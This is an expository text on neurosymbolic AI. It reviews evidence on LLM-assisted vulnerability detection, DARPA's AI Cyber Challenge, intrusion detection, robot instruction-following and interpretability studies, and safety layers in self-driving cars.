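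A static analyser examines a program's code without running it. CodeQL, a widely used one, can trace data from a *source*, where outsiders can enter text, to a *sink*, an operation that is dangerous if it receives the wrong text. In simplified form, its rule for a warning is

$$\text{source}(s) \wedge \text{sink}(t) \wedge \text{flow}(s,t) \wedge \neg\,\text{checked}(s,t) \rightarrow \text{warning}(s,t)$$

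In the van company's software, the source could be the customer's delivery note, and the sink could be a command that opens a file. If text from the note can reach that command without a check, a customer might be able to read other people's files.

CodeQL can compute data flow, but it needs a list of which functions are sources and sinks. It comes with lists for common software libraries, which leave out the functions that a company wrote for itself. This is the symbol-grounding problem again, with code in place of camera images. *IRIS* (2024) uses a language model to label the functions. A program inserts the labels into ready-made CodeQL rules, and CodeQL traces the data. The model then reviews the suspicious paths to remove false alarms.

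Of 120 known flaws in real Java projects, CodeQL alone found 27. IRIS, which combines CodeQL with GPT-4, found 55, still fewer than half. Its average false discovery rate, the share of warnings that are false alarms, was five percentage points lower than CodeQL's. IRIS also found four previously unreported flaws.

The method does not suit every kind of flaw. *ARQ* (2026) points out that tracing data from source to sink does not capture when a program releases memory or whether two names refer to the same memory. Detecting most types of flaw in C and C++ requires this kind of reasoning, and much of the software in vehicles and machines is written in those languages.

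### Rules written by a language model

IRIS still needs an expert to write a rule for each type of flaw. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents MoCQ, in which the language model writes the whole rule. The model receives an example of a flaw and a shortened description of the analyser's rule language. A checking program runs each draft on the example and returns any errors and the intermediate results, which show the step at which the rule stopped matching the flaw. The model has up to 20 attempts. Once a rule works, MoCQ makes it less specific to the example and tries to remove false alarms. Scanning new software then requires no language model.

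Li, Yao and colleagues used 212 known flaws to write the rules and 343 flaws from other projects to test them. The flaws covered 12 types across four groups of programming languages.

| Method | Flaws found (of 343) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 185 | 182 |
| Rules written by experts | 222 | 184 |
| Rules written by MoCQ | 269 | 197 |
| Both sets of rules | 292 | 229 |

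MoCQ found more flaws than either the model alone or the experts' rules. However, the model alone had to judge one file at a time, so it could not follow data between files. It is a weak baseline today because newer coding agents can search a whole project.

The checking program's feedback was essential for writing the rules. With all of it, MoCQ had a working rule for 77.4% of the examples. This fell to 1.4% without messages about syntax errors, 4.7% without messages about crashes, and 5.2% without information about missed flaws. However, *Less Is More* (2026) reports that unrestricted checking worsened the results of *QLCoder* (2025), which also has a model write complete CodeQL rules, because the model compiled and ran rules too often.

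In real applications, MoCQ's rules found 25 previously unknown flaws, 14 of which the maintainers had acknowledged. Model fees for writing the rules averaged $36 per type of flaw. The experts' rules took days to weeks to develop, judging by their revision dates.

Another experiment separated the contribution of the rules from that of the source and sink labels. It used the 132 Java flaws in the test set, with CodeQL as the analyser throughout.

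| | CodeQL's own labels | Labels from IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL's own rules | 37 found, 254 false alarms | 68 found, 324 false alarms |
| Rules written by MoCQ | 55 found, 256 false alarms | 82 found, 383 false alarms |

With the labels from IRIS, CodeQL's rules found 31 more flaws and MoCQ's rules found 27 more. The benefits of IRIS's labels and MoCQ's rules therefore overlap only slightly, and it makes sense to use both. But more than 80% of the warnings were false with either set of rules, with or without the labels. Changing the analyser made an even larger difference. With Joern, another static analyser, MoCQ's rules found 105 of the same 132 flaws and raised only 81 false alarms.

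### Newer models and general coding agents

A stronger language model might make the static analyser unnecessary. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* with Codex and Claude Code, general coding agents that search files, run commands and reason in several steps. The agents received a written request to look for flaws and had no internet access. The table gives the total results for the four types of Java flaw that IRIS covered in this study.

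| System | Flaws found (of 105) | Warnings | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 17 | 211 | 8% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 5% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 | 51% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 | 30% |

With a newer model, IRIS raised fewer false alarms but found fewer flaws. The same model found almost twice as many flaws when it worked as a general agent. Li, Jiang and colleagues conclude that fixed workflows can limit a strong model. In this test, IRIS still outperformed CodeQL alone, but it no longer had an advantage over a model without a specialised analyser.

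The agents' scores may be too high because these flaws were public and could have been in the models' training data. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, 21 of which were newer than the training data. Nine of Codex's 44 warnings counted as false, as did 103 of Claude Code's 131. On the 12 projects where IRIS could be used, its average number of warnings fell from 232 with GPT-4 to 22 with GPT-5.4, and its false discovery rate fell from 98% to 79%.

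Codex classified these warnings, including its own, as correct or incorrect, so the comparison between Codex and its competitors is not independent. People checked 621 of the classifications and agreed with 94%, so the overall results are probably right. Nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain, so a tool that raises few warnings may be accurate or may miss most of the flaws.

Explicit knowledge still helped the agents. In a test with 50 memory leaks in C and C++ programs, Li, Jiang and colleagues gave four tools a complete list of the functions that each project uses to reserve and release memory. With the list, CodeQL found 28 leaks instead of 3, Codex 45 instead of 34, and Claude Code 48 instead of 40. The agents gained less than CodeQL, partly because they had already found most of the leaks, but the list helped them find most of the leaks they had missed. In practice, somebody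 has to compile such a list and keep it up to date.

The agents also tended to miss flaws in large files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, neither agent identified the function that reserved the memory. File size made little difference to IRIS, because CodeQL works on a compact map of the code. Newer models have removed the advantage of one hybrid, but a static analyser could still help an agent with large files. The study did not test this, because it did not run the agents both with and without CodeQL.

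The general agents are also hybrids in the broad sense, because they use ordinary programs to search the code. The evidence suggests that letting the model control when tools are used works better than a fixed sequence of steps, at least for finding known types of flaw.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 final, in which seven systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credits for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in open-source software, including programs used in infrastructure and health care. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on older ones, so that the language models could not recall them from training.

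The systems earned points for an input that makes the program fail, which proves a flaw exists, and more points for a repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working. They could also earn points for judging whether another tool's warning was correct and for linking all the findings about one flaw.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and repaired 11. Many reports give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total.

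The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, so a company that installs one of them should expect less. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the flaws and repaired 25%. These figures are not fully comparable with the final's because the semifinal covered only five software projects and a team could only submit repairs for flaws it had found itself.

DARPA puts the average cost at 152 dollars per task, where a task is any single success, such as one proof or one repair. Several teams could succeed on the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of 359,000 dollars, including 82,000 on language models. That is about 5,000 dollars for each of the 72 different flaws found. A single team would have spent less but presumably found fewer flaws.

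The finalists used language models in very different ways. All seven ran *fuzzers*, programs that feed software large numbers of varied inputs and record crashes. Fuzzers run code instead of reasoning about it, so they are not symbolic methods in the narrow sense, but a reproducible crash provides the same kind of independent check. In six systems, language models wrote starting inputs for the fuzzers. Five systems also had models look for suspicious code and write inputs to trigger the flaw.

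Team Atlanta, the winner, combined many independent methods that shared their inputs, and used eight different repair agents. Trail of Bits came second with fixed workflows, using mid-priced models only where conventional tools were not enough. Theori, in third place, instead gave its models as much autonomy as possible. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and program analysis and used models to support them.

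The ranking does not establish that combining many methods is best, because the scores also depended on speed and on whether a system ran for six days without breaking down. A last-minute submission earned half as many points as an immediate one. Every team used both language models and fuzzers, so the results include no comparison with a team that lacked one of them.

Measuring how much each part of a system contributes requires ablations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system finds 45 flaws, but only 30 without its language model and 25 without its fuzzer. It loses 15 flaws without the model and 20 without the fuzzer, which adds up to 35. Either part could find the other ten alone. If the system instead found 20 flaws without the model and 15 without the fuzzer, the losses would add up to 55, more than the total, because some flaws would require both parts. A scoreboard would show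 only the total of 45 in both cases.

Zhang, Park and colleagues looked beyond the competition scores and compared the results with those of basic tools, flaw by flaw. Such a comparison can show what a whole system adds to a basic tool, but not what each component adds. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

The systems in the 2025 final also faced no opponent, and the planted flaws stayed the same whatever the systems did. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, teams attacked one another's software and defended their own. The 2025 scoring also penalized mistakes lightly. If half of a team's submissions were wrong, its score for that challenge fell by only 6%, whereas a software maintainer who receives one false report for every correct one may stop reading the reports.

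DARPA set aside a further 1.4 million dollars for finalists who applied their systems to important software outside the competition. By March 2026 the systems had found 83 vulnerabilities, the news site Cybersecurity Dive reported. Finding these flaws is better evidence of practical value than finding planted ones, although the count excludes the false reports that maintainers had to read.

### Detecting intrusions

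Repairing flaws leaves fewer ways into a system, but the company also needs to notice when somebody gets in. Intrusion detectors do this by monitoring network traffic or device behaviour. Imrell and colleagues summarise the main types of detector, which differ in what they compare current activity with.

| Comparison with | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| A list of known attacks | Few false alarms | Misses attacks that are not on the list |
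| Normal activity, learned from data | Can detect new attacks | Many false alarms |
| Legitimate behaviour, defined by people | Can detect new attacks and needs no training | Takes much work to write |

A hybrid can add written rules to a learned detector. In a water plant, some of these rules can come from physics. If a tank has a base area $A$, and water flows in at rate $q_{\text{in}}$ and out at rate $q_{\text{out}}$, then over a time $\Delta t$ the level should change by

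$$\Delta h = \frac{q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}}{A}\,\Delta t$$

Suppose the base is 10 square metres and the sensors report two cubic metres a minute flowing in and one flowing out. The level should then rise by 10 centimetres a minute. If the level sensor reports no change, at least one reading is wrong or water is leaking out, and the rule does not show which. The rule requires no examples of attacks, so in principle it also covers attacks absent from the training data, but it cannot detect false readings that agree with one another.

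*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) discusses KnowGraph, which adds weighted logical rules to a neural network that processes graphs. On data unlike its training data, KnowGraph reached an AUC of 91.2%, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal event 91.2% of the time. Measuring how much the rules contributed to this result would require a comparison with the same network without them.

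It also does not show how many alarms an analyst would receive. On a network with a million normal events a day, a false alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day.

In the version of their survey that covers work up to March 2026, Hakim and colleagues include 103 publications. They classify 22 as deep combinations of neural and symbolic methods and 55 as looser ones. The other 26 are not neurosymbolic and serve as a comparison. These counts do not show how many systems researchers tested against new attacks, on live traffic or with working analysts, but Hakim and colleagues say that standardised evaluation is at an early stage and that collaboration between people and AI is underexplored.

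They also report that closer integration often goes along with better performance. This is weak evidence that integration causes the improvement, because they selected papers partly for demonstrating the effectiveness of neurosymbolic methods, which would tend to exclude failures. They also acknowledge that their ratings of individual systems are their own judgements on a small sample.

Public datasets for intrusion detection add to the uncertainty. KDD Cup 99, long a standard dataset, comes from a network simulated in 1998 and contains many duplicate records, which give the most common attacks too much weight in a score. Even a flawless recording is limited in the same way as a recorded drive, because the intruder in it cannot respond to the detector. Researchers can leave one type of attack out of the training data and test on it, but only a type that somebody has already recorded.

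### A robot under attack

Once a detector raises an alarm, the system has to decide whether to carry on, since stopping is not always safe. Imrell and colleagues tested a set of logical rules for this decision on a simulated two-armed robot.

The detector gives each device $d$ a confidence $I(d)$ that it is under an attacker's control. The devices that count as compromised are

$$S = \{\, d : I(d) \ge \kappa(d) \,\}$$

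where the threshold $\kappa(d)$ is lower for devices that the current task requires. The robot counts as resilient if

$$(\delta(S) \wedge \gamma(S)) \vee \mu(S)$$

Here $\delta(S)$ means that no required device is compromised, $\gamma(S)$ means that performance is still acceptable, and $\mu(S)$ means that a countermeasure could restore both conditions. If the formula is false, the robot has to stop or go into a safe state.

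Suppose the care-home robot is carrying a tray, which requires its arm but not its loudspeaker. The threshold for counting a device as compromised is 0.5 if the task requires the device and 0.8 otherwise. The detector gives both the arm and the loudspeaker 0.6, so only the arm counts as compromised. The robot may continue if it can use its other arm, but otherwise it has to put the tray down safely or halt. The lower threshold makes the robot quicker to protect its most important parts, but also makes a false alarm about the arm more likely to interrupt the task.

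In all eight attack scenarios, the program behaved as the definitions require. This shows that the rules were programmed correctly, but it is only weak evidence that they protect against real attacks, because the simulated attacks imitated the expected effects of an intrusion and the tests did not include a physical robot. Like a shield, the rules also fail if their input is wrong, for example when the detector misses an attack on the arm.

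### Old rules, public rules and too many alarms

Rules about attacks and flaws go out of date. In September 2025, IRIS supported 11 types of flaw, and in the evaluation of QLCoder, it could be applied to only 24 of 65 flaws reported that year. Some of IRIS's rules contained so many sources and sinks that the analyser ran out of memory.

Results can also depend heavily on the examples used to build a tool's checks. KNighter, a hybrid that derives its checks from past repairs, found 57 of 138 flaws when Li, Yao and colleagues tested it with checks built from their own collection of examples. It found none of 110 when Li, Jiang and colleagues tested it with checks based on 18 repairs from the original KNighter study. The two tests also used different flaws and programs, so the examples may not explain the whole gap.

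The expert-written rules for CodeQL and Joern are public, so an attacker can study them to find out what they cover. Li, Yao and colleagues found 46 patterns that these rules did not cover, and the maintainers had adopted five of them by the time of publication. Keeping the rules secret would make such gaps harder to find, but it would also prevent outsiders from reporting them. Knowing a physical rule helps an attacker less, because an intruder who knows the equation for the water tank still has to falsify several sensors consistently to get past it.

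A rule that is reasonable in general can raise too many false alarms to be useful on a particular project. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings about one type of flaw in GPAC, a multimedia program, and 4,827 of them had the same cause. The rule requires a check wherever a function might return an empty value, but GPAC's programmers leave the check out because, by the project's conventions, the functions in question never return one.

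Li, Jiang and colleagues needed more than 150 hours to inspect 355 warnings from various tools, or about 25 minutes each. At that rate, one person would need about 2,700 hours for the GPAC warnings, more than a year of full-time work. Codex raised only four warnings about the same type of flaw in GPAC, all of which counted as correct. But in a sample of 300 CodeQL warnings, 24% counted as correct. If the sample is representative, about 1,500 of CodeQL's warnings pointed to real flaws, and an analyst who read only the four from Codex would have missed nearly all of them.

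## Studies with users and operators

A security warning is useful only if an analyst acts on it, and a shield protects a care-home resident only if somebody chose the right rules. One argument for hybrid systems is that symbols make both more likely. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) develops this argument in detail. Most readers cannot interpret the numbers inside a neural network, whereas people and programs can both use a symbol such as "kitchen". Shared symbols should therefore help people to state what they want, understand what the system will do, and correct it. People who can inspect the system's reasoning should also be better at deciding when to trust it.

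The framework has a shared store of rules and facts that people can edit at any time. One program decides in advance whether a person or the neural-symbolic hybrid should do a task. Another checks the hybrid's output and calls a person if, for example, confidence is low. The design is conceptual, illustrated with semi-autonomous driving and the ranking of security alerts. The work does not measure the benefits it proposes, so the evidence has to come from experiments with people.

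### Different words for the same request

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, showed 37 acquaintances, aged 11 to 85, videos of 12 tabletop tasks. Without seeing the standard instructions, the participants wrote down how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do each task, producing 363 different requests. In simulation, the robot model π0 succeeded in 23.0% of attempts with these requests and 36.1% with the standard instructions. The 36.1% figure comes from only one instruction per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But this version of π0 had been trained on reworded instructions, which should have made the gap smaller.

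Changing a single word in the instruction sometimes changes the result. The newer model π0.5 turned on a stove every time when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". Watts and Cui searched for such pairs of instructions, so most one-word changes probably matter less.

They also tested a remedy that uses explicit rules. A language model compared the results of many phrasings and wrote 10 to 20 rules, such as always using "plate" instead of "dish". A second language model then rewrote each request according to these rules before the robot moved. With the participants' requests, the success rate rose from 23% to 28–29%, a relative gain of 20–25%. Much of this gain came from the rewriting itself, since the relative gain over rewriting without the rules was only 6–11%, or two to three percentage points. The rewriting took about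 4 to 20 seconds, which may be acceptable for clearing a table but not for steering a van.

Anyone can read these rules, but they describe the model's behavior rather than what the user wants. They can also conflict between tasks. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another.

A robot can fail when an instruction is reworded, even if its model has preserved the meaning. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces many such failures to the part of the model that produces movements. The language part still distinguished the tasks, and replacing one internal feature raised the success rate from 60% to 96%. These findings support designs in which a separate planner turns varied requests into standard commands.

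The component that judges success can also be sensitive to wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested vision-language models on 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 checked rewordings of their goals. Rewording the goal could change a model's judgment of the same recording from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably fix this. A hybrid that uses such a model to decide whether a step is complete may therefore move on too early because of how the user phrased the goal.

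A model can seem robust to rewording because it ignores its instructions, as in the LIBERO tests. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording reduced success on one-armed tasks by 19% for π0.5 but by only 0.3% for another model, ACT, probably because ACT ignores its instructions. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a model that ranked second for robustness to other changes ranked fifth for robustness to rewording.

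None of these tests compared dialects. Watts and Cui cite a study that added Greek to a robot model and found that training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved the model's sensitivity to phrasing. This is encouraging for variation within a language, but it does not show how well a robot would understand a resident with a strong regional dialect.

### What people leave unsaid

People also leave out information that a listener can usually infer. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked how they would instruct another person to do them. The average instruction had 9.1 words for tasks with one step and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more.

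Xu and Wu measured what was missing by splitting each task into steps, each with an action, an object and a destination. *Coverage* is the share of these components the instruction mentions in any form. *Decomposition* is the number of steps the instruction states separately, divided by the number required. Suppose the care-home robot has to put two cups and a plate in a rack. "Put everything in the rack" covers all nine components but states one step instead of three, so its decomposition is 1/3. As tasks grew from one step to three or more, average coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.74 and average decomposition from 1.00 to 0.21.

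Xu and Wu then tested π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks. A language model wrote the instructions to match the patterns in the participants' answers, so the results below do not come from tests of the participants' own sentences.

| Wording of the instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Names every action, object and destination, step by step | 38.0% |
| Identifies objects and places from the scene, as in "the bin on the left" | 35.2% |
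| States only the desired result | 33.5% |
| Leaves out objects and destinations | 26.9% |
| States only the purpose, as in "I want to clear the table" | 22.8% |

The model did fairly well with descriptions it could match to the scene, but much worse when it had to infer the goal. Combining several objects in one clause also reduced success, from 23.5% to 15.9% on the 54 tasks where this was possible. People therefore shorten their instructions in one of the ways that most reduce the model's success. They may be more explicit with a robot than with another person, but many users will not know which details the robot needs.

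A symbolic planner could help by splitting the request into steps. When Xu and Wu gave the models correct steps one at a time instead of all together, all three did better. The weakest, π0-FAST, raised its success rate on multi-step tasks from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position between steps raised π0.5's success rate by a further 11.8 percentage points. But the experiment supplied the correct steps, which a planner would have to work out from "I want to clear the table".

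### Clarifying questions

A robot can ask when a request is ambiguous, for example whether the resident's cooking rule means "leave" or "do not enter".

Mohammadinejad and Thomason (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, combine such questions with a few demonstrations to choose the right formula. They report high accuracy after a few exchanges with an "oracle user", a stand-in who always answers correctly. A real resident may misunderstand the question or answer "yes" to end the conversation.

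*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study in which a real robot arm asked real users to demonstrate a task, sometimes after naming the feature of the task that it was unsure about. Naming the feature could help a person choose a useful demonstration. However, every feature the robot named was the right one, so the study cannot show how often a robot would ask about something that was already clear.

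Some needless questions are reasonable. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's preferred reading is wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user. If a question always resolves the ambiguity, asking is worthwhile when

$$p\,L > c$$

If a mistake is twenty times as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever $p$ is above 5%. When $p$ is just above 5%, about 19 of every 20 questions will confirm what the robot already planned to do. A low rate of needless questions is therefore a poor goal by itself, because a robot can achieve it by guessing in dangerous cases. An experiment would have to count both the interruptions and the mistakes they prevent.

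### Reading a formal specification

Engineers often describe formal rules as interpretable, meaning that people can understand them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, but none had tested it on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a simple capture-the-flag game, each with a specification for the robots on the blue team. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that can include measurements and time limits. For each position, participants judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, at least one such plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

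Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did much better on valid specifications than on those that allowed a loss, which they misjudged more than half the time. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

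The same mistake is easy to make with the care-home robot. Suppose the rule is that the robot eventually delivers the water and never enters the kitchen during cooking. This rule permits the robot to arrive six hours late or knock over a lamp on the way, but a reader who imagines only a good delivery may miss this. Before approving the rule, the reader has to search for bad behaviour that it allows.

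Simpler presentation did not solve the problem. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Most participants preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, though their scores varied widely, and they were just as confident when wrong as when right. This is worrying because an engineering team would probably ask people with this knowledge to approve a specification.

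A later experiment tested whether practice with examples helps. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, gave 55 adults ten specifications for a similar game. One group only judged them. The other two groups also had to draw paths that satisfied each specification, and in one of these groups a program rejected paths that did not. The table leaves out eight people who gave up and four who took part in a separate exercise.

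| Task | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the specification | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw example paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw example paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

With two possible answers, guessing would have scored 50%. All the groups did better than that, but the differences between them were not significant. With only 13 to 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Drawing also misled some participants. When a specification allowed a loss, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied the specification, so they could follow the rules and still miss the loss.

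One participant found a better method and imagined that the robot was trying to lose. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases, or having a program generate them. Generating them by program suits hybrids well, because a program that can check a path against a formula can also search for paths that barely satisfy it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that one tool of this general kind, which displays what a formula means and gives examples, helped its developers correct their own formulas for driving scenarios. They did not run an experiment with other users.

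*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examined how students of logic and experienced researchers misunderstand temporal logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that these participants too had more trouble recognising a run that broke a formula than one that satisfied it. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a more favourable result. In a survey of 25 people with a scientific or technical background, splitting a robot's task into a hierarchy of formulas made answers faster and more accurate. But the analysis excluded people who scored poorly, so it shows at most that the hierarchy helps readers who already understand the logic.

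Both game experiments set a demanding task, since participants had to consider every possible plan after a short introduction. Engineers who know their own system might do better, although real robots also have longer specifications. Formal rules can still be useful, because a program can enforce a rule even if nobody in the building understands it. But making rules readable is not enough for human oversight, since people may still approve rules that permit accidents, and the program will enforce those rules as written.

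### Explaining a shield

A shield's table of permitted actions is harder to read than a single formula. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, partly funded by RobustifAI, turns this table into a hierarchy of explanations. The delivery van on the icy street can illustrate the hierarchy's three levels, again with a risk threshold of 5%.

- **The state.** A decision tree sorts states into four classes. With three sections of road left, the state is *safe*, because every action is below the threshold. With two left it is *critical*, because only braking is. With one left it is *dangerous*, because every action exceeds the threshold. After a collision it is *unsafe*.
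- **The actions.** A further tree explains which actions the shield permits in a group of critical or dangerous states. With two sections left, it would show that the van has to brake because the lorry is too close.
- **The consequences.** If the operator asks why the van may not keep going, the system lists likely ways in which this leads to an accident, until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. Here one is enough. The van moves to the last section, brakes and slides into the lorry, which has a probability of 10%.

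The trees were much smaller than the tables. The table for the three-lane motorway had 232,216 entries, while a single decision tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, so most of the reduction came from replacing the table with a tree. With the hierarchy, the top tree had 57 nodes and the trees for actions averaged about 45. The hierarchy gained little on the simplest motorway, because a single tree had only seven nodes. The trees also depended partly on a person defining suitable quantities, such as the distance to the next vehicle.

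Tree size was the only measure of how understandable the explanations were, and they have yet to be tested with people. The results of Siu and colleagues are a reason for caution, since decision trees did not help their participants and shorter specifications were not significantly easier to judge. But explaining one blocked action is simpler than approving a whole specification, so the explanations may still help an operator with a specific question.

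They also explain only why the shield blocked an action, not why the van's learned controller chose a particular permitted one. If the world model underestimates the ice, the top tree will classify a dangerous state as safe and give a clear but wrong reason for it.

Asking people whether an explanation makes sense is not enough to test it. In the survey reported in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 12 people read two explanations of an agent's decisions, and nine found each one clear at first reading. A better test would be to ask them to predict what the agent will do next and compare their predictions with its behaviour.

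### Preferences as rules

Suppose a resident wants her glasses on the left side of the bed and no robot in her room before nine. A hybrid system can store both wishes as rules. She can ask which rules the robot has, and a carer can delete one without retraining anything. A network can instead learn from her reactions, which may capture wishes that are hard to put into words, such as how quickly the robot should approach her. But it is then difficult to list what the network has learned or to change one habit without affecting others.

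Users can demonstrate rules instead of writing them. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) describes a method that uses a person's examples to infer a formal description of where objects belong. In a box-packing experiment, people responded to a system that followed either these inferred specifications or explicitly stated ones. The results suggest that demonstrations can avoid some of the omissions and errors in explicit requests. Because both versions used formal specifications, the experiment does not show whether stored rules work better than preferences learned by a neural network.

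There is some evidence that people can improve a robot's plan by correcting its symbols. Scaraggi and colleagues describe a household system in which a language model plans cooking and cleaning tasks, a knowledge graph corrects the names of objects and actions, and a person helps fix the remaining errors. The system completed more tasks than the language model alone, but this comparison does not separate the person's contribution from the graph's.

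A preference can also conflict with a safety rule. The resident may want her laundry basket beside the terrace door, for example, despite the rule about exits. A designer can have the planner discard every unsafe plan before it considers preferences:

$$\pi^{*} = \underset{\pi \,\in\, \Pi_{\text{safe}}}{\arg\max}\ \sum_i w_i\, r_i(\pi)$$

Here $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of plans that obey the safety rules, $r_i(\pi)$ is 1 if plan $\pi$ satisfies preference $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the importance of that preference. If one of the preferences rewards closeness to the door, the robot would put the basket as close to the door as the exit rule allows. If a safety rule were only another term in the sum, enough preferences could outweigh it, as with the weighted traffic rules. A network that has learned both to follow the safety rules and to satisfy the preferences has no fixed priority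 between them unless a separate checker imposes one.

Someone still has to decide which rules count as safety rules. If the resident falls at seven in the morning, a robot that never breaks a "not before nine" rule will stay outside. None of the experiments above measured how people react when a robot refuses to follow a stored preference, or whether they rephrase the request to avoid the rule.

### Trust, over-reliance and workload

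Scaraggi and colleagues expect readable reasoning to reduce both over-reliance, in which people accept wrong outputs, and under-reliance, in which they reject correct ones. But they also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which they say covers 370 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decisions than in creative work, and when the AI alone was better than the person. Adding an operator to a good automated system can therefore make its decisions worse. The review covers AI in general, so it does not show whether symbolic methods would prevent this.

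An explanation can also increase trust without improving judgement. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust. They also cite experiments in which people who had to think actively about an AI's output relied on it more appropriately but liked it less. A designer who measures only satisfaction might remove the feature that prevents over-reliance.

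Active checking takes effort. In the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, drawing example paths roughly doubled the time, and 14 participants described the task as confusing or frustrating. Eight of them were in the group that drew paths without feedback, and only one was in the group with feedback. This suggests that feedback from a checker can make careful work more bearable even when it does not make people more accurate, although these comments are not a controlled measure of workload.

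Symbolic methods might save people effort by limiting when a system needs them. Scaraggi and colleagues describe a robot planner that calls a remote operator only for difficult movements involving contact, so that one person can supervise several robots. They also cite a security system that used analysts' findings to decide which alerts to investigate next. It detected attacks 79% faster than a fixed ranking, but that result measures neither fatigue nor the effect of symbolic rules. They note that developers in security work rarely monitor analysts' stress.

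## Records of deployed systems and reviews of the research

Serious accidents are too rare for most experiments to measure. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in the US cities where the robotaxi company operates are involved in about 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving $m$ million miles without such a crash would be

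$$e^{-0.21\,m}$$

Even a fleet with no serious crashes would need to drive about 14 million miles before anyone could be reasonably confident that it did better than people. A fleet no safer than people would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a serious crash. Over such distances, vehicles also meet roadworks, broken traffic lights and other conditions that no researcher thought to include in a test.

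Deployment records make it hard to isolate the effect of one component, because a company operates its whole system at once. It has little reason to switch off a safety check in half its vehicles to measure what the check contributes. It also keeps changing the software, the maps and the streets it serves. If the crash rate falls in a year when the company adds a rule checker, buys better sensors and expands into quieter suburbs, researchers can't use the record to tell the three effects apart.

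### Safety layers in commercial vehicles

Waymo uses a foundation model to generate its self-driving cars' paths. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another part is a vision-language model for unusual scenes. In an example from Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a vehicle ahead is on fire, and although the lane beside it is clear, the vision-language model prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow to control the car directly.

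The foundation model also produces explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo says these descriptions make it possible to check the car's decisions while it drives. A separate onboard layer verifies every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

It is unclear how much of the layer is symbolic. The limits and laws sound like written rules, but Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer may also be less independent than Waymo suggests, because the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, so the model and the layer could both miss the same pedestrian. Neither post gives the number of paths the layer rejects.

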